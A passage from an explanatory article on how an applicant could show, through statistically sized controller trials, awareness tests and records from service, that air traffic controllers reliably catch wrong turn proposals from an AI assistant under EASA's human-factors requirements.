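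The 5% limit has to come from the safety assessment. Suppose the assessment tolerates one bad turn in every 2,000 proposals, and the assistant is wrong once in 100. Controllers can then let through at most one wrong proposal in 20, or 5%. If the assistant were wrong only once in 500, controllers could let through 25% of its wrong proposals. If controllers can't meet the limit, the applicant can improve the assistant or add a simple software check that blocks turns towards other aircraft.

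### How many trials are enough

Suppose the controllers stop all 60 wrong turns. This doesn't prove that they always will. If they actually let through a share *p* of wrong proposals, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

With a true failure rate of 5%, the chance of no failures in 60 trials is about 4.6%. A rate above 5% would make a perfect result even less likely, so the applicant can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure:

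*95% upper bound ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty trials without a failure support a limit of 5%, and 300 support 1%. A few failures don't rule out success, but the applicant then needs more trials:

| Limit to demonstrate | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
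| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The applicant has to choose the number of trials in advance. Adding trials after each failure until the result passes would make the stated confidence false.

A small test can also reject a good design. If controllers let through 2% of wrong turns, the design meets the 5% limit, but it has only about a 30% chance of passing a 60-trial test that allows no failures. Its chance rises to about 55% in a 124-trial test that allows two failures. An applicant who wants a good chance of passing needs a larger test or a design that performs better than the limit requires.

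The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and three trials with the same controller are not. One who misses the first wrong turn is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by:

*1 + (m − 1)r*

Here *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between the same person's results. With three trials each and a correlation of 0.2, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 5% to 7%. The plan would just miss its criterion even if no trial failed. With 28 controllers instead of 20, there would be 84 trials, equivalent to 60 independent ones. The applicant has to take the correlation from earlier studies, because a set of trials with no failures gives no information about it.

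Getting 300 trials by showing 20 controllers 15 errors each would be much worse. At the same correlation, those trials are equivalent to only 79 independent trials, and they support a limit of 3.8% instead of 1%. The controllers would also soon learn to expect errors.

The bound also applies only to the mix of errors in the test. With 20 storm trials and no failures, the upper bound for storms alone is about 14%. If bad weather caused most of the assistant's errors in service, the 5% figure would be a poor guide to how often failures occur there.

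Some safety targets are too strict to demonstrate with any test of this kind. At 20 proposals an hour, one bad turn in 2,000 proposals is one every 100 hours, which is tolerable only if other protections catch nearly all of them. Suppose the assessment instead allowed one bad turn in 100,000 hours. If the assistant is wrong once in 100 proposals, it would make 20,000 wrong proposals in that time, and controllers could let through only one. Demonstrating this would take 60,000 trials without a failure. For such targets, the evidence has to come from the accuracy of the model and from independent protections, and the applicant should claim only modest credit for the controller.

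### Awareness and the comparison without AI

The experimenter could test the awareness criterion with SAGAT, ending each session with one unannounced freeze so that the questions don't interrupt later work. Some sessions should stop within two minutes of a cross-check and others well away from one, to cover both readings of HF-04.

The applicant has to show that any loss of awareness is smaller than the allowed 5 points. Finding "no significant difference" between working with and without the assistant is not enough, because a small study will often find none even when awareness has fallen. Suppose the difference in scores varies from one controller to another with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 controllers, the uncertainty is about 4 points, so if the average score drops by 1 point, the applicant can only just rule out a loss of more than 5. With eight controllers, the uncertainty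 is nearly 7 points, and the applicant would fail the test even if the average didn't change.

The comparison of bad turns needs an adjustment because one proposal in 20 was wrong in the test, while the assistant is really wrong once in 100. Suppose that controllers working alone choose a bad turn in 5 of 1,200 conflicts, or 0.42%. With the assistant, they let through 6 of the 60 wrong proposals, which is a slightly higher rate of 0.5% of 1,200 conflicts. At the assistant's real error rate, letting through the same 10% of wrong proposals means a bad turn in only 0.1% of conflicts, about a quarter of the rate without the assistant. Five bad turns are too few for a precise comparison, and the calculation leaves out mistakes that controllers make after refusing a good proposal.

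In this example, controllers do better with the assistant but miss the 5% limit by a wide margin. An authority would have to decide which result matters more. According to mefby, Issue 03 proposes some credit for a "net safety benefit". EASA could lower a system's required level of assurance by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This gives an applicant a good reason to include the sessions without AI, despite the expense.

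The adjustment also assumes that controllers would be just as careful if errors were rarer. If they relaxed and let through 42% of wrong proposals, the advantage would disappear. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests simulations that last months instead of days or weeks, to see how people's habits change as they work with AI. If one proposal in 100 were wrong, controllers would need 300 hours of simulation to see 60 wrong ones, or 15 hours each. If one in 1,000 were wrong, they would need 150 hours each, about a month of full-time work. The shorter test is realistic for a manufacturer, but the longer one is probably too expensive for most, although a few controllers could do it as a check on the shorter one.

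An air traffic applicant might borrow some criteria from existing assessments instead of inventing them all. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites work by Carvell, Thomas and colleagues that tests AI agents, with people involved, using a regulated assessment framework. Using such a framework makes the results easier for an authority to interpret. But a framework for judging whether someone can control traffic may not cover how well they check another party's decisions, so the tests would still need to include the wrong proposals.

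### Evidence from service

Once the assistant is in use, its records can replace some of the assumptions. EASA wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs and identify when communication with the end user broke down. This may mean recording voices, or even images of what the person did at the workstation. For a cross-check, a useful record would show when the proposal appeared, whether the controller looked at it, what the controller did and when the turn instruction went out. Controllers may reasonably object to cameras, so before installing any, an applicant should agree with them on how the employer can use the images.

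The records won't automatically show which proposals were wrong. If a controller accepts a poor turn and another aircraft happens to climb out of the way, nothing appears to have gone wrong. An air traffic control provider could replay the traffic afterwards and have software and experienced controllers judge a sample of the accepted turns. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, collecting 300 wrong proposals would take about 1,500 hours of operation. A busy control centre with many positions could log those hours within weeks.

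According to mefby, Issue 03 also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up experience. If controllers don't see the assistant's proposals, these operations can safely show how often it is wrong in real traffic, but not how often controllers would accept its errors.

### Is "timely" too vague to certify?

The argument for a number is that the applicant can otherwise choose a convenient meaning of "timely". One manufacturer could allow 30 seconds for a decision because that is the average, and another could allow 50 so that nearly everyone finishes. Both could call their requests timely, and an authority that rejected the first would have no figure to cite. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of the danger, because it was assessed under guidance that assumed "immediate action" without giving a figure.

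However, a single number would suit few systems. A rule that gave people at least 30 seconds to decide would exclude a useful five-second check of the landing gear speed. For conflicts between aircraft, it could push designers towards longer forecasts and more false alerts. The radar studies of pilots' responses to TCAS also show that a number does not guarantee performance.

CS 25.1302 is also worded generally, and it has applied to large aeroplanes since 2007 without setting a time for each task. Detect-and-avoid systems for drones suggest a good way to divide the work. Researchers measured how long pilots took, and an industry standard then set requirements for that function. EASA is following a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group that is developing standards for AI, and such a group could set similar requirements for conflict resolution or landing gear requests.

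General wording in the rule is therefore defensible, but the means of compliance under HF-04 is too thin to support it. EASA could keep "timely" and require the applicant to state, for each kind of request:

- the event that the time counts down to, and the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome
- the share of end users who must decide by then, and the confidence with which the trial has to show it
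- the wrong outputs that the trial included, and the workload at the time
- what the system does if nobody answers.

For the en-route assistant, the first two items might read: "The turn goes out 55 seconds after the message. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of licensed controllers decide on a wrong proposal within 50 seconds." An authority could reject that statement as too lenient or ask to see the data behind it, which it can't do with a bare assurance that the information is timely. The extra work would be hard to justify for a request that the person can easily reverse, such as a change to a distant landing sequence, so EASA could require it only for actions that soon become impossible to undo.
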